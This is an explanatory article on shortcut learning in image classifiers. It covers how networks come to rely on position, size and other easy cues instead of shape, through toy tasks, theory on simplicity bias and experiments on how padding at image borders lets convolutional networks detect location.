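# Shortcut features and the systematic failure of image classifiers on geometric configurations

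## What a shortcut is and what counts as a geometric configuration

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a set of categories, such as "dog" or "pneumonia". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic operations using adjustable numbers, called weights, learned from labelled examples. Many classifiers score very well on new images that resemble the training images, but fail in a repeatable way when an object is near the edge of the frame, looks very small, lies on its side or is oddly placed relative to its neighbours. These are all examples of geometric configuration, which means where objects or their parts lie in an image, how large they appear, how they are turned and how they are arranged relative to one another.

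Shortcut learning is part of the reason image classifiers fail on geometric configurations. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account. In its best-known example, a network classifies cows well when they stand on grass but can miss a cow on a beach, because most of the training photographs of cows also showed grass. The link between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation, which means that it holds in the data but is not part of what "cow" means. Grass is therefore a shortcut feature, while the animal's shape is the intended feature, the property that people mean the classifier to use. An object's position can also be a shortcut feature.

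### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, or three per pixel in colour. The simplest kind computes a score for each class by multiplying each pixel value by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant, with different weights for each class. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the example of a two-by-two-pixel image and the classes cat, chicken and dog. Suppose their scores are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The softmax function raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities of 21%, 69% and 10%, so the classifier outputs "chicken".

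Training sets the weights. For each labelled image, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. The program then works out how the loss would change with each score. For the chicken picture, these rates of change are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10, which are the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. A small step in the opposite direction raises the chicken score and lowers the other two. The program repeats this over thousands or millions of images. The procedure includes no description of a chicken, so the classifier can learn to use any combination of pixels that lowers the loss on the training images.

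A fully connected network stacks several layers of such sums, with a non-linear step between them (often replacing negative values with zero). Every unit in the first layer has its own weight for every pixel. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, in Dive into Deep Learning, calculates that a first layer of a thousand units needs a billion weights for a greyscale photograph of a thousand by a thousand pixels. *Convolutional Nets*, a set of Princeton University lecture notes, describes the disregard for spatial structure as the design's fundamental flaw, because the network has to learn from scratch that neighbouring pixels are related.

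A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the whole image and produces a map of how strongly each spot matches. A three-by-three filter has nine weights for each colour channel, whatever the size of the image. If a pattern moves ten pixels to the right, its peak in the map moves by the same amount, a property called equivariance. Taking the map's average or maximum over all positions then discards the location, so the final output stays the same when the object moves, which is called invariance. On a finite image, equivariance holds strictly only away from the borders, and convolutional networks can also detect location.

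Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its attention layers then update each patch with a weighted sum over all the patches. Attention by itself ignores layout. If someone scrambles the patches, the outputs are the same but in the scrambled order, as the *Transformers* chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Computer Vision* explains. The network therefore adds a learned position code to each patch, but at the start of training these codes carry no information about the two-dimensional grid, so the network has to learn the grid from data. With 1.3 million training images and without strong safeguards against overfitting, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' vision transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar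 size, but they matched or beat those networks when trained on 14 million to 300 million images.

Models that match images to text do not need a fixed list of classes. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained one such model, CLIP, on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its input. In a batch of *N* pairs, training pushes the embeddings of the *N* true pairs together and those of the *N*² − *N* false pairs apart. CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs each give about a billion false pairs. To classify an image, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for every class, and the model picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the image's. *Generative Models* (2026) describes these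 text embeddings as fixed classifier weights. No one has to collect labelled examples for the new classes, but the images and captions on the web have regularities of their own.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a small problem to show what a shortcut is. The task was to tell stars from moons in images of 200 by 200 pixels. Half of the 4,000 training images had a star, always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the other half had a moon, always in the top left or bottom right.

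Their taxonomy sorts the possible decision rules for such a task into nested sets. The widest set holds every rule, including useless ones such as "answer star whenever there is a white pixel", which fails on the training images because moons have white pixels too. The next set holds the rules that classify the training images correctly. Some of these overfit, which means they fail on new images even from the same source. A table that stores the 4,000 training pictures with their labels would be an extreme case. A smaller set of rules also passes an i.i.d. test, which uses new images drawn from the same distribution as the training images. Shortcuts are in this set, but they fail an out-of-distribution test, where the images differ systematically from the training images. The innermost set holds the intended rule, which passes both tests.

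At least three rules pass the i.i.d. test on stars and moons. A network can classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars. As long as the stars and moons appear in the same quarters of the image and at the same sizes, adding more test images cannot show which rule a network has learned.

So the experimenters made 2,000 test images in which either shape could appear anywhere on the canvas. A fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 units had reached 100% accuracy on the training images, and it easily classifies new images with the old layout. On the randomised images it scored 51.0%, which is about chance. A small convolutional network scored 100% on both sets.

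The convolutional network's 100% score does not prove that it used shape. The test randomised location but not size, so a network that counted white pixels would also have scored 100%. Geirhos and colleagues point out that varying the size would expose such a rule. They also write in a footnote that a convolutional network cannot take the location shortcut "by design", but later in the paper they write more cautiously that convolutions make location harder to use, which is the safer claim to apply to larger networks.

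### Why location is the easy rule here

Location and shape are both valid solutions under the training set-up. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the argument by three of the same researchers, concludes that there is no reason to expect the network to prefer one. For a fully connected network, though, the two rules differ greatly in difficulty, as the arithmetic below illustrates. The sizes are invented, and the weights are not those of the trained network.

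Suppose every star has 600 white pixels and every moon has 400, with white counting as 1 and the background as 0. A single linear unit, the weighted sum from the start of the chapter on softmax, can separate the training images. It gives each pixel in the top right and bottom left quarters a weight of +1, and each pixel in the other two quarters a weight of −1. A training star then scores +600 and a training moon −400, so the rule "star if the sum is positive" classifies every training image correctly without a hidden layer. But a star in the top left scores −600, so the unit classifies it as a moon. When both shapes are equally likely to appear anywhere, the unit is right about half the time, close to the 51.0% that the real network scored.

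A rule that counts white pixels is as simple in form as the location rule. If every weight is +1 and 500 is subtracted from the total, stars score +100 and moons score −100, wherever they lie. But the gap between the classes is only 200, compared with 1,000 for the location rule with weights of the same size.

A single linear unit, however, cannot implement a shape rule that works at all positions. Suppose the star and the moon each have 500 white pixels, so that pixel count cannot distinguish them. To keep the counting simple, suppose also that a shape crossing one edge of the canvas re-enters at the opposite edge. As the star moves through every possible position, each of its pixels covers each place on the canvas exactly once, so its average score is 500 times the average weight, plus the constant. The moon's average score is the same, so no threshold can have every star above it and every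 moon below it, whatever the weights.

A fully connected network needs separate hidden units to detect a local pattern, such as the point of a star, at each position. A shape that fits in a 30 × 30 pixel box has 171 × 171 = 29,241 possible positions on this canvas. The training set has 4,000 images, and none shows a star in the top left. A convolutional filter that detects the point of a star in one place applies the same weights everywhere else.

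### What makes a feature a shortcut

Location was a shortcut in this task because people wanted the network to classify by shape. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended solution depends on the observer. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition, and argues that any definition has to compare one feature with another. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses a working definition close to the original, in which a shortcut feature predicts the label in the training distribution but not within particular subpopulations at test time.

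Whether a geometric property is a shortcut depends on the task. In one exercise in Dive into Deep Learning, a digit appears in one of nine cells of a grid, and the classifier must identify which cell. Position is the intended feature here. If the grid wraps around, so that its borders give no information about position, a convolutional classifier that averages over all positions cannot solve the task. The same invariance to position is useful when the task is to tell a star from a moon.

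Five geometric factors account for most of the failures that researchers have studied.

| Factor | What varies | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Where in the frame the object lies | A star moves from the top right to the top left |
| Size | How much of the frame the object fills | A dog that filled the picture is now twenty pixels high |
| Viewpoint | The side from which the camera looks, and how the object is turned | A bus lies on its side; a chair appears from above |
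| Arrangement of parts | Where the parts of one object lie relative to each other | A face has its mouth above its eyes |
| Relations between objects | Where separate objects stand relative to each other | A cup is under the book and no longer on it |

The first two concern one object and the frame, and a photographer can change either by stepping sideways or back. Changes in viewpoint are harder for a classifier to handle, because turning a solid object reveals some surfaces and hides others. The last two require comparing places in the image, which some networks cannot do. A single convolutional layer gives the same response to identical patches wherever they lie, so it cannot use height in a passport photograph to distinguish an eye from a nostril. Foundations of Computer Vision gives a small example for distance. In a network of two convolutional layers with filters three units wide,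 no unit connects to both the first and the seventh input, so the network cannot compare them. Adding more layers or attention removes that particular obstacle.

Colour, texture and background content do not count as geometric configurations. A classifier that recognises a cow by the grass under it is using a shortcut, but not a geometric one. The shortcut would be geometric if the classifier relied instead on the cow's position below the horizon.

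### Three causes of failure

A shortcut is one possible cause when a classifier errs on an unusual configuration. Another is a coverage gap, meaning that the configuration was rare or absent in training, whether or not it correlated with any label. A third is an ambiguous view, which hides the object's structure so that no observer could identify the object reliably.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, give the first two a precise form. Write *y* for the label and *a* for some other attribute of the image, such as the quarter in which the object lies. The probability of meeting a given label together with a given attribute is a product:

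$$p(y, a) = p(y \mid a)\, p(a)$$

A spurious correlation is a change in the first factor between training and test. In the stars and moons example, the probability of a star given "top right" was 1 in training and about one half in the randomised test. The second factor hardly changed, because each quadrant held about a quarter of the objects both times. A coverage gap is a change in the second factor. Wiles and colleagues distinguish low-data drift, where $p_{\text{train}}(a)$ is far smaller than $p_{\text{test}}(a)$, from unseen data shift, where $p_{\text{train}}(a)$ is zero. Other papers make the same division between the two factors. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the same three names, while *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) calls a change in the first factor correlation shift and a change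 in the second diversity shift.

A small change to the toy problem produces a pure coverage gap. Suppose that in training, stars and moons appear equally often all over the left half of the canvas and never in the right half. Location then doesn't predict the class, so there is no location shortcut to learn. A fully connected network will still do badly on the right half. The pixels there are zero in every training image, so the loss gradient for the weights attached to them is always zero, and those weights keep their random initial values.

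A shortcut and a gap in the training data can overlap as causes of error. In the original problem, training never showed a star in the top left, and the location shortcut also gives the wrong answer there. The shortcut makes the error predictable, because a network that classifies by location will call that star a moon every time, whereas a gap alone gives no reason to expect one wrong answer over another. The two effects also don't simply add up. In experiments that included skin-cancer images, *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* found that unfamiliar patterns in the test images could reduce a model's reliance on spurious features, which surprised the researchers. Unfamiliar geometry may not have the same effect.

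When two shapes are each shrunk to a single white pixel, the view is ambiguous, and more training images will not help because the picture no longer shows which shape it was. Similarly, a mug photographed with its handle turned away may look exactly like a tumbler. The best a classifier can do is report the probability of each class. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning, a blurry photograph is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt, and the expected loss is lowest when the model outputs exactly those probabilities. Even that ideal model will be wrong on four such photographs in ten. A model that answers "shirt" with 99% confidence has chosen the more likely label but is overconfident.

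The framework of Wiles and colleagues has no separate category for ambiguous views, where the label may be correct but the image does not contain enough information to determine it. They vary label noise, but this involves corrupted labels. Geirhos and colleagues come closer to addressing ambiguous views by requiring an out-of-distribution test to have a well-defined intended solution. They reject white noise as a test image because it has none. An image of a mug that could also be a tumbler fails the same requirement, so a classifier's wrong answer is poor evidence of a shortcut.

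Different causes can produce the same error. If a classifier labels a dog "bird" when the dog occupies only a few pixels in the corner of a photograph, small objects in the training set may mostly have been birds, the set may have contained almost no small objects, or the dog may be too small for anyone to recognise. Separating these causes takes tests that change one condition at a time.

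## Why training settles on the easier feature

On the stars and moons, location and shape were equally accurate in training, so a network could use location without losing training accuracy. But networks can also settle on a feature that is less accurate than another one in the same images. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explained this by separating a feature's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label on its own, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A network can favor a fairly predictive feature that is easy to extract over a more predictive one that is hard to extract.

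### Predictivity, availability and shortcut bias

Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set the two properties separately. Each example starts as two numbers, $z_s$ for the possible shortcut and $z_c$ for the intended feature. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. Within a class, each number follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of $y\mu_s$ or $y\mu_c$. Anyone who guesses the label from the sign of one number is right with probability

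$$\rho_i = \Pr(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right], \quad \text{so} \quad \mu_i = \sqrt{2}\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(2\rho_i - 1)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the predictivity, and erf is the error function, which measures area under the bell curve. A predictivity of 0.90 requires a class mean of √2 × erf⁻¹(0.80), or about 1.28, and a predictivity of 0.85 requires √2 × erf⁻¹(0.70), or about 1.04.

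The model receives neither number directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

The vectors $w_s$ and $w_c$ have length 1 and random directions, and the amplification factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how available each feature is. Doubling $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut a larger part of the input but no better at predicting the label.

After training, the experimenters give the model 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, spread evenly over a grid, and record each decision $\hat{y}$ as 1 or 0. They then compute

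$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Reliance is +1 for a model that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the intended feature. The optimal classifier's reliance is subtracted because even that classifier makes some use of the shortcut. In these experiments, the values of the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. With predictivities of 0.90 for the intended feature and 0.85 for the shortcut, the optimal classifier gives the intended feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut and is right 90.7% of the time. A model that uses only the shortcut is right 85% of the time, almost six percentage points less than the optimal classifier,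 even on an i.i.d. test.

When both features were equally predictive (0.90), networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In one setting, where the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the intended feature, the bias grew as the experimenters added layers. Linear models were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer with a non-linear step was enough to create a bias.

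In the linear case, amplifying a feature doesn't change the best rule, because if the feature becomes 64 times larger, dividing its weight by 64 gives the same output. The two classes overlap in these data, so the logistic loss, the two-class version of the loss described earlier, has a single minimum. Training that runs long enough will reach that minimum at any amplification, but this isn't guaranteed for a network with a hidden layer.

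Hermann and colleagues also derived the bias mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In their derivation, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut whenever $\alpha_s\mu_s$ is greater than $\alpha_c\mu_c$. With means of 1.04 and 1.28, this happens once the less predictive feature's amplification is about 1.24 times the other's. This figure is only illustrative, because the derivation assumes that examples of a class lie close together, while a predictivity of 0.85 implies a good deal of overlap. The derivation also uses a quadratic approximation instead of the network's exact formula.

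### What availability means for small objects

In photographs, availability depends partly on how many pixels an object covers. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random places in images of 224 by 224 pixels. The circle's colour was the shortcut feature, and the square's colour was the intended one. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on these images. As the circle grew relative to the square, the network relied on it more than the optimal classifier would. At an availability ratio of four to one, the network favoured the circle even when it was the poorer predictor.

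A dog twenty pixels high and twenty wide covers less than 1% of such an image. If its surroundings correlate with the label in training, even imperfectly, the network may learn them even though the dog's shape predicts the label better. However, the experiment did not measure how size affects the use of shape, because the circle and the square carried information only through their colour.

A second, more direct test used Waterbirds, a set of images that combine photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. The classifier had to name the type of bird. It became more accurate on images where the bird and background did not match when the experimenters enlarged the birds, removed patches of background or removed the background's colour. Enlarging a bird also hides some of the background, so the test cannot separate the benefit of making the bird more available from that of making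 the background less available.

### Digits and vehicles

Researchers had already studied this tendency as simplicity bias, the inclination of standard training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined "simple" exactly for artificial data. A feature is simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes as well as that feature allows.

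Their best-known experiment combined handwritten digits from MNIST with small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Each training image stacked a digit with a vehicle, a zero with a car in one class and a one with a truck in the other. To see which half a network used, the experimenters shuffled one half across the test images so that it no longer matched the label. The accuracy of four convolutional networks fell to chance when the digits were shuffled and did not change when the vehicles were shuffled. One of them, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when it had only the vehicles to learn from, so it was able to learn from the half it had ignored. Since a digit is a shape, the easy feature need not be a colour or a texture.

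Later experiments gave similar results. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), accuracy was about 48% with random digits and 99.9% with random vehicles. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) used all ten classes of each collection and found that longer training did not reduce the reliance on digits.

Shah and colleagues also trained networks on artificial data in which one simple feature gave the right label 95% of the time and several complex features each gave it 100% of the time. Fully connected networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on the test. Without that feature in the data, the same networks reached 100%. The researchers varied the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, but found no combination that fixed the problem.

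These tests measure only a network's output. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, also examined the values in the middle layers. He trained small fully connected networks on the digit-and-vehicle images in successive rounds, and in each round he blocked the main directions the weights had used in earlier rounds. In the early rounds, swapping the digits changed nearly every answer and swapping the vehicles changed almost none. Yunis then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell cars from trucks using those values. The probe was right 65.1% of the time for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for networks from late rounds, where chance is 50%.

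So the network still carried information about the neglected half, although its output ignored it. It is less clear how much of that information was there because of training. Even a layer with random weights passes on some information about an image, and Yunis warns that the absolute numbers are probably high because the probe was nearly as large as the network. Still, if a network already represents the intended feature, retraining its last layer may be enough to make the output depend on that feature.

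### A proof for a linear shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a network learns the easy feature first in a problem where the difference in difficulty can be stated exactly. Every input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match (the exclusive-or rule, or XOR). Neither number alone gives any information about the label, and no weighted sum of the two separates the classes. The third number equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, so a single weight is enough to use it. The remaining numbers are noise. Location and shape differed in difficulty in much the same way for a fully connected network on the stars and moons.

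The network has one hidden layer and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each batch of examples. At first all the outputs are close to zero, and every example affects the weights about equally. The weights on the third number and the weights for XOR both grow by a roughly constant factor per step, but the initial push is larger for the third number by a factor of about √*d*. The network soon bases nearly all its answers on the third number.

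After that, the shortcut hinders learning of the intended feature. The logistic loss hardly changes the weights for examples that the network already classifies correctly and confidently. Most examples are now of this kind, so they stop contributing to the growth of the XOR weights. Examples that break the shortcut still have a strong effect, but there are too few of them. As *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on those that break it. This happens even when there are enough training examples for the network to learn XOR if the third number were noise. Pezeshki and colleagues had earlier called such an effect gradient starvation, as *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) recounts.

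The proof requires small initial weights, large batches of fresh examples and a very strong correlation. As *d* grows, the share of exceptions has to shrink towards zero, faster than 1/log *d*. For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and an idealised calculation but no full proof. In the simulations the network did learn XOR eventually if exceptions were common enough, using different hidden units from those that carried the shortcut, and it did not forget the shortcut. The calculation follows a single hidden unit, whose XOR weight grows at the rate

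$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

In this simplified model, the intended feature grows at a rate of about 0.09 when 1% of the examples are exceptions and about 0.40 when 10% are. Ten times as many exceptions therefore make it grow more than four times as fast.

### Training as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. To pass on the labels of *N* images, a sender could first write down a classification rule and then correct its mistakes. Leaving out the part that is the same for all rules, the cost in bits is

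$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of rule *p* and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfection costs. A simple rule has a small $L$. With few images that advantage decides the outcome, but with many images the second term dominates. The table compares three rules, with invented figures for $L$ and $D$.

| Rule | Length of the rule | Extra bits per label | Cost for 1,000 images | Cost for 20,000 images | Cost for 1,000,000 images |
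|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 10,100 | 500,100 |
| Intended feature | 2,100 | 0.1 | 2,200 | 4,100 | 102,100 |
| Complex cues that differ by source | 12,100 | 0 | 12,100 | 12,100 | 12,100 |

The shortcut is the best rule up to 5,000 images, and the intended feature is the best from there to 100,000. Beyond that, the best rule identifies an image's source, such as a particular hospital, and uses cues that hold only for that source. It will fail on images from a new hospital. Adding data can therefore eliminate one unreliable rule and later introduce another. If the shortcut is right on every training image, however, it incurs no extra penalty per label, so the switch to the intended feature never happens. Collecting more images of the same kind would not have helped with the stars and moons.

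Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured MNIST digits, which networks had to classify as below or above five. The networks could use the digit's shape, its colour or a small watermark in the rightmost column of pixels. The watermarks were highly predictive, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. They trained networks on training sets of many sizes and recorded the size at which the main feature changed. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

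The theory assumes that a network behaves on average like an ideal compressor and that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, but real networks switched gradually and mixed features near the switching point. The theory also does not explain why colour is easier to learn than shape, because ease of learning is an input to its calculation. Marty and colleagues estimated the length of a rule from how many examples a network needed to learn it when no other feature was informative.

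### Data, architecture or training procedure

Hermann and colleagues regard shortcut bias as an inevitable consequence of non-linear architectures. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) provides evidence that the training data can be enough to produce it. The experiment trained linear classifiers on textured digits, using ten fixed image representations that ranged from raw pixels to the embeddings of large pretrained models. When the texture matched the label perfectly in training, average accuracy was 98.7% on test images that kept the match and 0.5% on images where texture and digit disagreed, so no representation, including raw pixels, scored above 5% on the latter. A linear model can therefore take a shortcut too, if the shortcut predicts the training labels perfectly. In Hermann and colleagues' data, neither feature was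 a perfect predictor, so the linear models benefited from using both.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* puts more weight on the training procedure. According to its analysis, computing each update from the whole training set favours shortcuts, whereas using small batches favours the intended feature. In an experiment with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the bias, and adding random noise to the pixels increased it. The proof assumes that the network already contains separate subnetworks for the shortcut and the intended feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's networks also learned from batches but ended up on the shortcut. Both results can be true, because LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem requires a vanishing share of exceptions and large batches, which average out much of the randomness that small ones introduce.

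Another finding makes it less likely that SGD is the main cause. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* summarises work by Chiang and colleagues, who used an example from Shah and colleagues to compare the volumes of weight settings that produce a simple rule and a complex one. The volume for the simple rule is about a million times larger, so many other search methods would probably find that rule too.

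Simplicity bias may also be what makes networks useful, because without it a large network might memorise its training images. Shah and colleagues note that researchers had often credited it for networks' ability to generalise well. In the compression account, it also keeps a network from adopting complex cues tied to one source, as long as the training set is not too large. A method that simply pushed networks towards complexity might therefore replace a location shortcut with memorisation. However, the preference for simplicity lowered accuracy on an ordinary test when a 95% feature displaced several perfect ones.

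### Which visual factors networks prefer

None of these theories predicts whether position is easier for a network to learn than shape or colour. Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) measured this directly in *DiagViB-6*. Their benchmark uses MNIST digits on a grey background, with six factors that can be varied independently: position, size, shape, hue, lightness and texture. A network is trained to classify one factor, such as shape, on images where a second factor is perfectly correlated with it. The test images remove this correlation. The researchers tested all thirty ordered pairs of factors, with three values per factor, so chance accuracy was about 33%.

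ResNet-18 used position as a shortcut for every other factor, although the smaller convolutional network trained on the stars and moons had ignored it. ResNet-18 never used texture as a shortcut for anything. Substitutions generally went in only one direction. For example, a network that used hue in place of size did not use size in place of hue.

The ranking depends on the data. In this benchmark, networks recognised texture with only 62% accuracy even without a competing factor, against at least 99% for the other factors. But Hermann and colleagues note that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, tend to classify by texture more than by shape. Eulig and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 that had already been trained on ImageNet, and kept its convolutional layers unchanged. It used position less often than the networks trained from scratch, and even used hue as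 a shortcut when the task was to name the position. Eulig and colleagues suggest that ImageNet teaches a network little about where things are. They also note that they chose the values of each factor by intuition, so the benchmark does not measure a factor's general strength as a shortcut.

Counterexamples in the training set helped a great deal. When the task was shape and the shortcut was hue, accuracy on images that broke the link between them rose from 0% with no counterexamples to 98% when 5% of the training images were counterexamples. With 10%, only texture remained vulnerable. Adding new combinations of factors weakened the correlation but helped much less if the combinations in the test were still missing from training. When the task was size and the shortcut was hue, adding one, two and three new combinations raised accuracy from 1% to 19%, 42% and 53%. When the task was shape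 and the shortcut was position, ResNet-18 still relied on position after three additions.

Variety in some classes did not protect the others either. Eulig and colleagues varied the second factor freely for two classes and kept it fixed for the third. For shape, ResNet-18's accuracy on the third class averaged only two points higher than with a perfect correlation in all three classes. If a training set shows cats and dogs all over the frame but birds only in the top right corner, the cat and dog images will probably do little to help the classifier recognise a bird elsewhere.

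## How an object's position and size become cues

ResNet-18 used position as a shortcut for every other factor in Eulig and colleagues' benchmark, even though it averages each feature map over the whole image just before computing class scores. Because of such averaging, Geirhos and colleagues state in their footnote that convolutional networks cannot take the location shortcut. This would be correct for an infinite image, but real images have borders.

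### How borders reveal location

In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) used a very small network to test the belief that pooling removes information about location. The network had one layer with a single five-by-five filter, followed by global max pooling, which keeps only the filter's largest response. They put the same image patch in the top left corner for one class and in the bottom right corner for the other. The network classified the patches perfectly, though it could only have guessed if pooling had removed their location.

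The reason is that the filter does not treat all pixels equally. In the usual arrangement, the filter's centre visits every pixel in turn, and zeros fill the places where the filter sticks out over the edge (zero padding). Kayhan and van Gemert counted how many filter positions reach each pixel. For a row of $n$ pixels and a filter of $2k+1$ weights, the count for pixel $a$ is

$$C(a) = \begin{cases} a + k & \text{if } 1 \le a \le k \\ n - a + k + 1 & \text{if } n-k \le a \le n \\ 2k + 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

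For a row of five pixels and a filter of three weights ($n = 5$, $k = 1$), the counts are 2, 3, 3, 3, 2. Each end pixel misses one of the three weights, and the two ends miss different ones.

A filter can turn this difference into a signal. Suppose its weights are 0, 0 and 1, so its response equals the pixel just to the right of its centre. If a bright pixel is at the right end of the row, the response is 1 when the filter is centred on the fourth pixel. If the bright pixel is at the left end, the filter would have to be centred one place beyond the edge to give the same response, and it is never centred there. The largest response is therefore 1 for the right end and 0 for the left end, and pooling preserves that difference.

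A single small filter affects only the outermost pixels, but the effect builds up over layers. Ten layers of the filter above would shift the whole picture ten pixels to the left and delete whatever crossed the edge. Many networks also shrink their feature maps between layers, so one step in a late layer corresponds to many pixels in the image.

To measure how far the effect reaches, Kayhan and van Gemert shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56 by 56 pixels, placed each at the top left or bottom right of a black canvas, and added black borders up to 512 pixels wide. A ResNet-18 trained to classify the location could still do so 128 pixels from the border, which is farther than any pixel in a standard 224 by 224 image is from its nearest border (at most 112 pixels). Filters pretrained on ImageNet and then frozen allowed location to be classified farther from the border than random filters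 did, so ordinary training on photographs had made location easier to extract.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, found the same ability in larger networks. They froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained one small extra layer to turn their features into a map that rises steadily from left to right, whatever the image shows. The rank correlation between the predicted and correct maps was 0.93 for ResNet-152 and 0.74 for VGG-16, an older network, but only 0.01 when the extra layer used raw pixels instead. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) later removed the zero padding from VGG-16 in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, and the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38.

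### The Red-Green experiment

A network that can extract location may still ignore it, as the small convolutional network trained on the stars and moons did. Kayhan and van Gemert therefore built a task in which location was available but irrelevant. Each image shows a red and a green block, four pixels wide, on a black canvas of 32 by 32 pixels, and the label depends only on whether red is to the left of green. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were about eight pixels from the top, and pairs with green on the left were about eight pixels from the bottom. One test set kept these positions and another swapped them.

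The network had four convolutional layers and global max pooling. The researchers trained it on 2,000 images, repeating the training ten times for each of four ways of handling the image border. "Valid" convolution keeps the filter entirely inside the image. Full convolution adds enough zeros around the image for every filter weight to pass over every pixel. Circular padding fills the space beyond each edge with pixels from the opposite edge.

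| Border handling | Filter positions per pixel, five-pixel row | Accuracy, positions as in training | Accuracy, positions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid convolution | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Usual zero padding | 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With the usual zero padding, the network misclassified more than 90% of the swapped images, far worse than chance, because it had mostly learned "top" and "bottom". With equal counts, it could not learn these positions, and swapping them made no difference. Circular padding did worse than full convolution because it brings in content from the opposite side of the image, so a red block to the left of a green one is also to its right.

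The i.i.d. test is a poor basis for choosing a network here. The network with zero padding scores ten percentage points higher on it than the one with full convolution (first accuracy column), but fails when the positions change.

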